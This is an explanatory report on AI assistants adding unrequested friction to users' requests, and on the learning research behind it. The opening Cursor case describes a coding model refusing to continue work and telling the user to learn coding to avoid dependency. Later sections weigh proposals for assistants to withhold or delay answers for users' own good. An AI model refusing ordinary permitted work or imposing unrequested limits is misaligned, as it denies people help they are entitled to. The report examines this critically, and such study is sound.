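# Unrequested friction from AI assistants: when making users try first, slow down or reflect is justified

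## What unrequested friction is

Most AI assistants do what a user asks as directly as they can, producing a translation, a letter or a piece of code within seconds. *Friction* is any step, delay, limit or question that makes getting the result take more effort. For example, an assistant can ask the user to try first, give a hint in place of the answer, or make the user wait. People who favour adding friction worry that users who hand a task over will lose the skill behind it, or never build it. Friction is *unrequested* when the user neither asked for it nor agreed to it, and whoever added it did so for the user's own benefit. Whether that is justified is a question of both psychology and ethics, and it is hardest to settle for adults, who can decide for themselves what to practise and what to hand over.

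### The Cursor case

In March 2025, an apparent example of unrequested friction spread from the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model. In *Cursor told me I should learn coding*, janswist (2025) reported that he had installed the editor the day before on a trial subscription and spent about an hour "vibe coding" a racing game, which means letting the model write the program from plain-language instructions. At 750 to 800 lines the tool stopped, and he asked why. Shilov printed the full reply in *AI tool tells user to learn coding*. The tool told him that writing the code "would be completing your work" and that he should develop the logic for the fading skid marks himself so that he could understand and maintain it. It ended by explaining, "Generating code for others can lead to dependency and reduced learning opportunities."

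The wording comes from a screenshot that janswist posted. He later found a second, similar reply in his history, received after "nagging" the tool to go on. The press covered the story before anyone had explained it. Shilov guessed that the cause was either a deliberate policy for trial accounts or a hallucination, meaning output that the model made up. *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025), published on 17 March, reported that Cursor had not commented.

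A less dramatic explanation then appeared in janswist's own thread, with a screenshot dated the same day. A poster writing on behalf of Cursor's makers ("we tell the AI it cannot write any code") thought janswist had pressed a button called Quick Question, which makes Cursor instruct the model, at that time Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reply only in text. In this account, janswist was pressing for more code, the instruction forbade it, and the model generated a teacher's reason for refusing. janswist agreed that this was what had happened; he had not known that code generation belonged to a different part of the editor. The explanation is still one poster's reading of a screenshot, hedged with "seemingly", but it fits the facts better than a fixed line limit, since another user in the thread had files of more than 1,500 lines and had never received such a reply.

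So nobody seems to have designed the lesson. Cursor had designed a mode for answering questions without writing code, and the model generated the remark about dependency. The remark also did not suit janswist particularly well. He described himself as a senior developer with no experience of games who wanted to see how the tool worked and "save my fingers a bit". The model had no way to determine whether he would have gained from writing the skid-mark logic by hand.

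### One request, several replies

Research on AI also uses the word friction in other senses. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, use it for the points where a conversation with an assistant goes wrong, which they find in 49.7% of the conversations they analysed. This friction is mostly unintended. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, study friction in a sense closer to this report's, meaning constraints that a designer adds on purpose to slow, limit or redirect what the user does in each exchange.

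A small request shows how much room there is between helping and refusing. Someone has a spreadsheet with one sheet of invoices (number in column A, amount in column B) and another, called Payments, with the same two columns for the money received. They ask for a formula that shows what each customer still owes. A full answer is one line, `=B2-SUMIFS(Payments!B:B,Payments!A:A,A2)`, which adds up every payment that carries the invoice's number and subtracts the total from the amount billed. An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

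| Reply | What comes back | What the user does before having a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The formula | Pastes it in |
| Answer with explanation | The formula, and a note that a simple lookup would find only the first of two part-payments | Pastes it in, and reads the note or skips it |
| Offer of a choice | A question: the finished formula, or help with writing it? | Answers the question |
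| Request to try first | An invitation to post an attempt | Writes one, right or wrong |
| Hints only | "Which function adds up only the rows that meet a condition?" | Builds the formula from the hints |
| Delay | The formula, after a wait | Waits |
| Refusal | Advice to learn the function | Works it out alone or goes elsewhere |

The order is rough. A ten-second wait is less of a burden than an attempt, and being offered a choice takes almost no effort for a person who knows what they want. *HelpCoach* (2026) is a research system that offers such a choice. It shows people who are stuck on a problem the kinds of help they could have, such as a hint, an example or a question to test themselves on, and lets them choose.

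The replies also add effort in different ways. Chen and Gero collected 73 designs from 24 papers and sorted most of them by mechanism. Some ask the user to contribute (such as by trying first), some restrict access to the result (such as by delaying it), and some change the output (such as by giving hints instead of an answer). Chen and Gero count friction as productive only if the extra effort goes into the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the reply. They rejected several of their own early ideas, including replies in randomly alternating capitals and replies that shook on the screen, because the extra effort went into deciphering the text.

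### Who chose it, and what for

The same delay can be welcome or insulting depending on where it came from. Users choose friction when they type "don't give me the answer, ask me questions" or switch on one of the learning modes some products now have. An *operator*, the business or person who builds a product on an AI model and sets its instructions, can choose it for everyone who uses the product, as Cursor did with its Quick Question mode. An employer can build checks into the tools its staff use, and a teacher can configure a chatbot to make students do part of the work. If none of these people has given an instruction, the assistant follows its *default*, which comes from the way its developer trained it. Saying that the assistant chose the friction is shorthand for this.

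Friction also serves different purposes. Much of it is meant to improve accuracy. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines beneficial friction as "speed bumps" that organisations add to workflows for more responsible and successful use of generative AI. Its example is a tool that highlights possible errors in a machine-written draft so that employees check them. The aim is a better draft, and any improvement in the employee's own writing is a bonus. Other friction prevents harm, as when an assistant asks for confirmation before deleting a folder. Some friction is meant to make people use the product less. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, want assistants to suggest a break when they detect over-reliance, and want enforced time quotas for people who ignore the suggestion. Chen and Gero considered long waits but dropped them because a lockout, which may suit an app that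 people are trying to give up, risked feeling punitive in a short exchange with a chatbot.

Unrequested friction, in the sense that matters for skill, is friction the user did not choose, meant to help them learn or keep a skill. Some cases are borderline. An adult who joins a course has agreed, at least loosely, to the teacher's demands, so a chatbot that enforces them is not overriding anyone. An employer who makes staff write a first draft before using AI may be protecting their skills or protecting the firm in case the tool fails, and the staff may not know which.

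Early work on friction in AI did not classify it by whether the user had consented to it. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, arranged useful friction along two axes: whether it inhibits or stimulates action, and whether it serves a definite goal or opens up new possibilities. The four resulting types are self-control ("saving me from myself"), the interruption of autopilot behaviour, prompts to act, and deliberate inefficiency that leaves room for exploration. The self-control type presupposes a person with clear goals and a motive to change, which an assistant cannot take for granted in a stranger. Chen and Schmidt also separated hard friction, which is built into the technology and often paternalistic, from soft friction, which works through attitudes and social norms, and they warned that no form fits every case. They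 give the example of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Some drivers hung weights on the wheel or wedged in an orange to imitate the pressure. People who do not share the purpose of the friction tend to look for a way round it, and a chatbot user can easily switch to another chatbot.

### Why a general-purpose assistant is the harder case

A tutor who holds back an answer is doing the job, because the student has come to learn and the syllabus lists what they must be able to do. Teaching software can be given the same information. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured for their classes, includes a procedure for extracting from each teacher's instructions whatever the student must "do, supply, attempt, decide, or demonstrate". The procedure warns against assuming that every educational chatbot works by questioning,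 and it allows for one that demands nothing of the student. Even in a classroom, then, the researchers looked for a stated requirement rather than inferring one from the general aims of education.

A message to a general-purpose assistant rarely reveals whether the sender wants practice or a result. Shao and colleagues had AI classifiers label 249,834 conversations held on the Claude website in April and May 2026, and people clearly go there for both. The classifiers found the assistant teaching in 67% of the conversations assessed on that point. When the task was to create a spreadsheet, the assistant worked alone or with minimal human input in 42.9% of cases. Neither figure measures what people wanted, since a person may ask for an explanation only to check the result, and a person who steers the work closely may not want to learn how to do it. Still, with a share so close to half, the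 type of task gives little indication of the user's purpose. The wording of requests does not help much either. Users mostly stated vague, high-level goals, and in 41% of conversations they asked for the whole output at once without breaking the task down.

Three adults might send an AI assistant the same request for a formula to use on the same invoices. The first is a shop owner doing the accounts on a Sunday evening, who will not need the formula again. The second is a trainee accountant who will have to take an exam without AI. The third is a bookkeeper who used to write formulas like this from memory but has lately been asking an assistant for them.

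Every form of friction in the table only gets in the shop owner's way, except perhaps the explanation, which is easy to skip. The trainee risks *failure to acquire*, where the skill never forms because the tool does the work from the start. The bookkeeper risks *deskilling*, the weakening of an existing skill through lack of practice. A request to try first might help both somewhat, but in different ways. The trainee may not know enough to try and may need a worked example, whereas the bookkeeper may need only a nudge.

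Knowing who is asking would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter. The trainee might have a client waiting and be happy to study in the evening. The bookkeeper might be delighted never to write another formula. An assistant could ask, and a question takes little time, but the shop owner would have to answer it too. Without more information, the developer's default applies to all three.

### The proposal of 2026 and the case against it

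Chalkidis and Søgaard have made the most direct recent proposal for changing that default. They argue that assistants have learned to solve tasks eagerly with as little user involvement as possible, which leaves people to edit prompts and check results, if they do even that. They propose "critical AI feedback", in which the assistant would occasionally prompt the user to attend to the conversation, take part in the work and reflect on the answer. A developer could bring this about through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, or through training, by adding a reward for critical thinking to the other rewards that shape the model's behaviour.

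Chalkidis and Søgaard tried everyday tasks on the model DeepSeek V3.2. When they asked for a recipe, it gave a long answer. When they added an instruction to "balance fulfilling the user's requests with protecting the user's cognitive abilities", it replied with questions. They call these "toy" examples and say that the effects still need empirical assessment.

The proposal has two problems even before anyone tests it. Asking what is in the fridge improves the recipe at least as much as it makes the cook think, so an assistant that asked would be doing its ordinary job. The sample instruction also goes further than the proposal, replacing occasional prompts with questions in place of long answers and making no exception for someone in the shop owner's position. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that the extra effort might lead people to use assistants less, an outcome the two welcome. Some of the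 case for critical feedback is therefore a case for reducing use, and a user could accept one and reject the other.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports the general aim with experimental evidence that people's performance fell sharply once the assistant was gone. It compares AI assistants with good human collaborators, who "know when *not* to help", and calls for AI that optimises for people's long-term capability. It also argues that surface-level interventions cannot achieve this, and an extra paragraph in a system prompt seems to be such an intervention.

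The opposing view is that an assistant should do what the user asks. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification of their behaviour, includes a clear version of this view. Under the specification, which belongs to a research project and does not govern a deployed product, a model should be "non-paternalistically helpful", meaning that it should not override people's choices for their own good. If a request carries risks that the user may not have considered, the model should "make those risks clear and then respect their choice". On this view, a model that substitutes its own judgment on matters that are the user's to decide usurps the choice, and needless gatekeeping harms the people it is meant to help. An assistant that followed the specification could tell the bookkeeper that unused skills fade, but it would then provide the formula. The disagreement with Chalkidis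 and Søgaard is about whether the assistant may withhold or delay the answer when the user has heard the warning and still wants it, or was never given a choice.

Some researchers who share the worry about skills doubt that prompting is the right remedy. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points out that earlier work concentrated on how the assistant should respond, for instance by withholding answers, although users also decide how much thinking to hand over when they choose what help to request. Its approach is to help users regulate that choice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) raises the possibility that people who repeatedly meet the same reflective prompt may learn to get past it without thinking. A professional who reflects only when the system asks may also be left without either that help or a habit of reflecting once the tool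 changes.

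## Desirable difficulties: when extra effort helps people learn

Much of the psychology behind holding back an answer comes from Robert Bjork of the University of California, Los Angeles, who introduced the term *desirable difficulty* in 1994. A desirable difficulty lowers people's performance while they practise but improves what they later remember or can transfer to a new problem. Bjork developed the underlying theory with Elizabeth Bjork, a psychologist at the same university. Their evidence comes largely from students in laboratories and classrooms who were there to study whatever material the researcher chose, unlike someone who asks an assistant for a formula.

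### Performance now and learning later

A 1978 study by the psychologists Baddeley and Longman for the British Postal Service examined how postal workers should learn to type newly introduced postcodes. They varied how much the workers practised each day and over how many days. Workers who spread their practice out learned the keystrokes better, but they were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind colleagues who practised intensively, which was true during the training.

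Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), who review this study in *Learning Versus Performance*, use it to distinguish performance from learning, which people easily confuse. Performance is what anyone can observe during practice or just after it. Learning is the more lasting change that lets a person still do the thing weeks later or in a different setting. Either can occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment, rats that explored a maze for ten days without a reward seemed to make no more progress than rats that were never rewarded. When the researchers put food at the end on the eleventh day, the rats' errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start. Crammers show the opposite pattern, doing well the next morning but remembering little a month later. Pasting in a formula from an assistant is an extreme case of performance without learning, since the spreadsheet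 is correct whether or not the person has learned anything.

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain the gap with two quantities. *Storage strength* is how entrenched a skill or piece of knowledge is, which depends on how well it connects with other things the person knows. *Retrieval strength* is how easily it comes to mind at the moment, which depends heavily on recent use and cues in the surroundings. A childhood telephone number may have high storage strength but, thirty years later, hardly any retrieval strength. The door code of a holiday flat has high retrieval strength during the stay but low storage strength, so it is forgotten by the following month. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength.

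The distinction between storage strength and retrieval strength was old. In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, Bjork and Bjork (2020) say the new part of their theory is how the two affect each other. When storage strength is high, each round of practice raises retrieval strength more. But when retrieval strength is high, meaning that something already comes to mind easily, studying or recalling it again adds less storage strength. Reconstructing a half-forgotten formula a week after reading it therefore does much more than repeating it after ten seconds, which does very little. On this theory, some forgetting is useful because it lets the next attempt add more storage strength.

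Bjork and Bjork also assume that storage strength never declines once built up, so unused memories become hard to reach but are not lost. If that is right, a bookkeeper who can no longer write a familiar formula unaided still has most of what they learned through practice, and should relearn the formula faster than a beginner could learn it. Someone who has pasted in every formula from the start has much less to recover.

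### Four ways to make practice harder

*Spacing* means leaving time between practice sessions on the same material. Retrieval strength drops during the gap, so the next session adds more storage strength than it would have without the gap. Bjork and Bjork call this one of the most general and robust effects in the history of research on learning and memory. Researchers who study movement propose a related explanation, that learners have to rebuild a sequence of movements after a gap but can reuse the version still in mind if they repeat it immediately.

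*Interleaving* means mixing different kinds of task instead of finishing one kind before starting the next. Shea and Morgan (1979) had people learn three patterns for knocking down small barriers as fast as possible, with 18 attempts at each. Those who practised one pattern at a time improved faster, but when they were tested ten days later with the patterns in random order, they seemed to have learned virtually nothing. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) found a similar effect in mathematics when they taught people formulas for the volumes of unusual solids. A week later, those who had practised the formulas mixed together solved 63% of new problems, against 20% for those who had practised one formula at a time. Mixing may help because it makes learners notice how the tasks differ, or because they have to recall each method every time it comes up.

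*Self-testing* means trying to recall material instead of rereading it. Recalling something makes it easier to recall later, and learners also find out what they don't know, which is hard to judge when rereading a familiar page. Even a failed attempt can make the next study session more effective.

*Generation*, which means producing an answer or a procedure instead of being shown it, is the effect most relevant to the dispute about assistants. Bjork and Bjork write that learners who look up or are told something they could have worked out "rob" themselves of a powerful opportunity to learn. The effort seems to matter too. In an experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people answered fairly easy general-knowledge questions and predicted which of their answers they would later remember giving. They expected to remember their quick answers better, but they remembered more of the slow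 ones.

The word "could" limits the Bjorks' remark to things the learner has the means to work out. An assistant can also use some of the four effects more easily than others. Spacing and interleaving are ways of arranging many practice sessions, so an assistant that receives a single request can at most ask the person to recall or generate something now. Spacing works because people half forget something they have already learned and then retrieve it. Making someone wait ten seconds for a formula involves neither, unless they happen to use the wait to think.

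### An experiment on testing and rereading

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, examined whether tests help only because they expose students to the material again. They had 120 undergraduates read two short texts, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. Each text contained 30 ideas that the researchers could score. The students then reread one text for seven minutes and spent another seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, without feedback. On average, they recalled about 70% of its ideas.

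The researchers then gave a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week, with a different group of students for each delay. After five minutes, students recalled 81% of the ideas from the text they had reread and 75% from the text on which they had tested themselves. After two days, they recalled 54% from the reread text and 68% from the tested one, and after a week, 42% and 56%. At the two longer delays, students remembered more after one test than after a second reading, even though rereading showed them the whole text and the test gave them only what they could already recall.

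A second experiment varied the number of tests given to 180 students, who each read one text. At the end of the first session, the students rated from 1 to 7 how well they thought they would remember the text in a week.

| What students did | Times they read the text | Their own forecast (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied four times | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
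| Studied three times, then one test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Studied once, then three tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who had only read the text were the most confident and, a week later, remembered the least. The difference between students who took one test and those who took three was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favors testing, because each test lasted ten minutes and each study period five, so students with three tests spent 35 minutes on the text and those with none spent 20. The extra time cannot explain the results of the first experiment, where the times were equal and the pattern was the same.

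It is less clear how far the result generalizes. The final test asked students to do exactly what they had practised in the earlier tests, which Roediger and Karpicke offer as one possible explanation of the benefit. The students studied a page of facts, whereas writing a formula or a covering letter also takes judgment. The study also covered only a week, and people use skills at work for much longer. Roediger and Karpicke add that the limits of the effect were not yet known, and they suspected that tests help most when they come soon after learning and when people can answer most of the questions.

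### Learners misjudge what helps them

Studies often find this misplaced confidence in students. In a 2011 survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students picked cramming over spaced study as the more effective method. In another, 84% named rereading among their study strategies and 11% named practising recall.

Showing people their own results does not necessarily correct their beliefs about what helps them learn. In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) asked 120 undergraduates to learn the styles of 12 little-known landscape painters from six paintings each. For half the painters, students saw all six paintings in a row. The other painters' works were mixed together. Students then had to name the painters of new paintings. Kornell and Bjork expected students to learn more from the unmixed order, since it makes it easier to see what one painter's works have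 in common. On the first round of the test, students named the painter correctly 61% of the time for painters whose works had been mixed and 35% of the time for the others.

During the test, students learned after every answer whether it was right. Afterwards, they said which order had helped them more. Mixing had worked better for 78% of them, yet 78% also said that seeing an artist's paintings in a row had been at least as good. Kornell and Bjork argue that successive paintings by one artist feel easy to take in, and people mistake that ease for learning. The two researchers noted that they had probably fallen for the same illusion when they made their prediction.

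An experiment in university physics more closely resembles an assistant that asks the user to try first. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly split 149 Harvard students between two classrooms. In one, students tried to solve problems in small groups with the instructor's help, then received the full solution. In the other, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened and filled in the answers on the same handouts. The groups swapped methods for the next topic. Students who had tried first scored almost half a standard deviation higher on a test at the end of the class, but rated their own learning more than half a standard deviation lower. Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the class with group work disjointed.

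Students took the test right after the class, so this experiment shows better understanding that day but cannot show that it lasted. Those in the trying-first condition also had classmates to argue with and an instructor to ask, which a person alone with a chatbot lacks. Still, there was a large mismatch between what students learned and what they felt, so a user's irritation is weak evidence that friction has failed to teach anything. Irritation is no evidence of success either, because a developer who treated every complaint as proof of learning could justify any obstacle.

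Explaining the reasons for extra effort may help. Deslauriers and colleagues began a later course with a 20-minute talk on why effort can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said their view of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. There was no comparison group without the talk, so the course itself might have caused some of this change. Bjork and Bjork, however, admit they once thought, "somewhat naively", that showing people the benefits would be enough to make them adopt harder methods. They now regard persuading learners as a major challenge, because the effort comes immediately and the benefit later.

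### When difficulty does not help

Bjork and Bjork have always stressed the word *desirable*, because many difficulties are undesirable "during instruction and forever after". A difficulty helps only if it prompts the mental work involved in learning, and learners who lack the background to respond to it don't benefit. The right level of difficulty therefore depends on what the person already knows.

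Kornell and Bjork measured what happens when a task becomes too hard. They gave 20 students word puzzles in which one word fits six blanks, as "fire" does before "cracker", "wood", "truck" and "arm". When the six clues for a puzzle came together, students later remembered 34% of the solutions. When clues for different puzzles were mixed, the puzzles were nearly impossible to solve, and students remembered 22%. The researchers had designed the task to produce this result, but it shows that the same change in order can help with paintings and hurt with puzzles. Zulkiply (2012) also lists several earlier studies in which people learned categories better when the examples of each came together, although more recent research has tended to favour spacing.

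Sometimes people can cope with a difficulty but spend their effort on something that doesn't help them learn. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Viewers of the poor lecturer expected to remember less but remembered just as much, so the awkward delivery made the lecture unpleasant without teaching them anything extra. Chat replies in alternating capitals, which Chen and Gero tried and rejected, would presumably also be unpleasant to read without helping people learn.

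Feedback also matters, though less consistently. Roediger and Karpicke's students gained from tests without feedback, but they could already recall most of the text. Someone who cannot recall the material or solve the problem has nothing to strengthen. In *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention* (Karpicke and Roediger, 2007), people learned lists of words. Repeated testing beat repeated study in the first experiment, and alternating between study and tests worked best. In the physics classes, too, the full solution followed every attempt. An assistant that asked for an attempt and then left the user with a wrong formula would omit part of the method used in these experiments.

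### Studying a solution or attempting one

Research suggests that people sometimes learn better by studying worked examples, which are problems shown with full step-by-step solutions, than by trying to solve problems first. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who studied worked examples alongside some practice problems with students who solved all the problems themselves. The students who studied examples needed less time to learn and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.

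Sweller explained such results by the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A beginner facing an unfamiliar equation searches for any move that might bring the goal closer, which takes up the attention needed to notice the problem's structure. Someone reading a solution can give their attention to that structure instead. On this view, a beginner who receives a complete, explained answer may learn more than one who has to struggle.

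The advantage shrinks as people learn. In experiments with trade apprentices, Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and their colleagues found that worked examples helped inexperienced trainees, but solving problems worked better once trainees knew the subject. They named this the *expertise reversal effect*. Guidance that helps a beginner becomes unnecessary for an experienced person, who has to use attention to reconcile it with what they already know. This fits well with the generation effect, because people need experience to generate the answer themselves.

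The learning scientist Manu Kapur reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Sweller's. In his experiments on what he called *productive failure*, students tried to invent a way to measure how much a set of numbers varies before being taught the standard deviation. They produced many ideas, but hardly any of them found the accepted method. A teacher then compared their ideas with the correct method. On later tests, these students did about as well at routine calculations as students who were taught first, and better on conceptual questions and new kinds of problem.

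Researchers who favour worked examples and those who favour productive failure still disagree about beginners. The first group argues that some experiments on productive failure changed more than whether teaching or problem-solving came first. In their own experiments, teaching first worked better when the material was complex. A 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur found an average advantage for attempting problems first, though not for younger schoolchildren. The two sides disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Worked examples do well on speed and accuracy with similar problems, while productive failure does well on understanding and transfer to new problems.

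The two sides of this debate agree on more than the argument suggests. Kapur's students failed at a problem that their teachers had chosen carefully and that let them use what they already knew, and expert teaching always followed. Nobody in the debate recommends that a beginner struggle with an arbitrary task and then give up, but an assistant would cause this if it refused to write a formula and stopped there.

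### The assistance dilemma

Designers of teaching software had to settle these questions in practice long before chatbots. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven worked on Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student through each step of a mathematics problem, mark each step right or wrong and offer hints on request. In 2007 they reviewed experiments with these programs and gave the name *assistance dilemma* to the problem of how a learning environment should balance giving help against withholding it. Help saves time and spares students from floundering, but it may also remove the effort that teaches them. Withholding help preserves that effort, but the student may get nowhere. Koedinger and Aleven called the right balance a fundamental open problem and wanted research to identify the conditions under which giving help works and those under which withholding it does.

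Their programs offered a compromise that many people would now suggest for chatbots. They gave a series of hints, starting with a general pointer and ending with one that more or less gave the answer. When Aleven and Koedinger examined the logs of a geometry tutor, they found that students often clicked through the early hints too quickly to have read them and stopped only at the last. The designers had intended the hints as step-by-step help, but these students used them to get the answer.

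Ryan Baker, Koedinger and colleagues observed classes using this kind of software, looking particularly for "gaming the system", which included rushing through hints and guessing until something was marked correct. Students who often gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after the researchers allowed for prior knowledge. Chatting with a neighbour or doing nothing was much less closely related to low scores. The study cannot prove that gaming caused the lower scores, because a dislike of mathematics may have led some students both to game more and to learn less.

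Students who took the answer could still learn from it. Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines later found that students who spent time thinking after they reached the last hint tended to learn more. These students seemed to be using the answer as a worked example. What people do after getting the answer may therefore matter as much as how long the software delayed it, but designers have much less control over what people do.

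### Conditions for a desirable difficulty

Bjork and Bjork endorse three tests for judging a difficulty in advance: it should be relevant to the task, it should be something the learner is not already doing, and the learner should eventually be able to overcome it. With the research on feedback and hints, they suggest that a difficulty is likely to be worth its cost to a learner when:

- the person will need to do the task later without help, since the benefit comes only then;
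- the extra effort is practice at the skill itself, and the person would not otherwise get that practice;
- the person knows enough to make a meaningful attempt, or good teaching follows at once;
- the person sees a correct answer afterwards and takes the time to compare it with the attempt.

The shop owner, who will not need the formula again, fails the first condition.

For the trainee accountant, who must take an exam without AI, the third condition determines what kind of help makes sense. If the trainee has never met the function that adds up only matching rows, research on worked examples favours showing the finished formula with an explanation, then asking for a similar one on a different sheet without help. Trying first without instruction could also work, as it did for Kapur's students, if the explanation that follows addresses what the trainee tried. A few days later, the trainee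 knows enough to benefit from recalling the formula, and seeing it again would mostly just increase their confidence.

The bookkeeper, who used to write these formulas from memory, is the best person to ask to try first. On the Bjorks' theory, a successful attempt adds most to learning when the knowledge is still there but hard to recall. Someone who once knew all this doesn't need a long explanation. But the attempt is only worth making if the bookkeeper still needs to write formulas unaided and the assistant then shows the correct one.

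## Cognitive offloading and the loss of skill

Getting a formula from an assistant is *cognitive offloading*, the use of an action or outside tool to reduce the mental work a task demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviewed the research when the typical tool was a smartphone, with examples such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People have always done such things, so offloading cannot be harmful in itself. Any harm depends on which work a person hands over and whether they will later need to do it themselves.

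AI assistants make the question more pressing because they take over more kinds of work. A notebook stores information, a calculator computes and a map helps people navigate, but, as TIME (2026) points out, an assistant can also summarise, come up with ideas and make decisions. "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours," Risko told the magazine.

### Why people hand work over

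Risko and Gilbert explain offloading as a choice that depends on what people believe about their own minds. People judge how much effort a task would take in their head or with a tool, and how likely each method is to work. Those judgments can be wrong. In a 2020 experiment by Sam Gilbert and colleagues, people had to remember to perform small actions during a computer task. They could rely on memory and earn the full reward, or set reminders and earn less. They chose reminders more often than was best for their earnings, partly because they underrated their memory.

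The bookkeeper who used to write formulas from memory may therefore ask an assistant because it is quicker, or because they no longer trust themselves to get the formula right. This self-doubt is hard to correct, because someone who never tries never finds out that they could have managed. The habit of not trying can also form quickly, before any knowledge is lost. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment in which some people answered hard trivia questions with Google and others from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. Of those who had used it before, 30% did not try to answer a single easy question from memory.

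Offloading also has benefits. It can give a better result for less work, and it can free memory for something else. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one computer file before studying another remembered the second file better, as long as they could rely on the first being saved. But people tend to remember less of what they have stored, partly because they put less effort into learning it. They also become easier to mislead. In the experiments in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers slipped extra items into the lists people had stored, and people rarely noticed. Many later remembered the false items as real. Those people had written the rest of the list themselves, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a new formula may have nothing to compare it with.

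### Whether a skill shared with a tool is lost

If a person and a tool together do a task well, it isn't obvious that the person has lost anything. The University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading*, a short note on Risko and Gilbert's review, links offloading to the *extended mind*, a philosophical idea that supports this view and that Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind.

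Their example was about beliefs, but it extends easily to skills. On this view, a bookkeeper who reliably produces correct formulas with an assistant still has the skill of producing them, and part of that skill is now outside the bookkeeper's head. Few people mind that accountants no longer do long division by hand, and this view is a good reply to anyone who thinks only unaided performance counts.

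But Clark and Chalmers attached conditions that an assistant often fails to meet. Otto always has his notebook with him and trusts it automatically, and its entries are there because he once accepted them as true. A company can change or withdraw an assistant, and an exam board can forbid it. Automatic trust is unwise when the tool sometimes makes mistakes. The user has also never seen a new answer before, so asking an assistant is more like asking a colleague than checking one's own notes. The extended-mind reply is therefore strongest where the tool will remain available and nobody needs the old skill to check its work.

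### What people might lose

Strictly, "deskilling" means losing a skill, as a bookkeeper might. People often also use the word when a trainee accountant fails to acquire a skill in the first place. They use it, too, when a job comes to require different skills, as when accounting software moved bookkeepers from adding up columns to advising on tax. In that case, a test of the old skill would show a decline even if the bookkeeper had become better at the job.

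It can be hard to tell whether people who rely on an assistant are losing skills or just learning different ones. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers about working with AI. In 12 of the 13 interviews, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or which library to choose, because the assistant had already answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and the overall design of a system, so this could be a sensible change in what juniors learn from seniors. However, most of them also thought their learning had become shallower, and one said that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". These are impressions, and people are poor judges of their own learning, though the developers were reporting a drawback of a tool that was convenient for them.

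In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review in a cognitive science journal, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills from *basic cognitive abilities*. Skills are learned behaviours such as doing arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic abilities are capacities such as attention and working memory that every skill draws on. Cash and colleagues expect that handing practice over to AI will "almost certainly" compromise the learning of skills, but they think basic abilities may be more resilient. Their main reason is research on brain training, which finds that people who practise memory games get better at those games and hardly improve at anything else. If practice does so little to raise a basic ability, they reason, offloading may also do little to lower it.

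The inference is plausible but not secure, since an ability that practice cannot raise might still decline with disuse. Cash and colleagues mention one exception, that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob put the gain at roughly one to five IQ points for each extra year. Cash and colleagues leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could lower basic abilities by a similar amount. For adults who ask for help with spreadsheets, there is currently much better reason to worry about their spreadsheet skills than about their attention in general.

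### Learning something new with an assistant

The best-known experiment on failure to acquire a skill took place in a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, to practise mathematics with only their textbooks and notes, with a plain chat window for the AI model GPT-4, or with a "tutor" version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. The four 90-minute sessions made up about 15% of the course, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without any help.

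| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook classes | Exam score without help, compared with textbook classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

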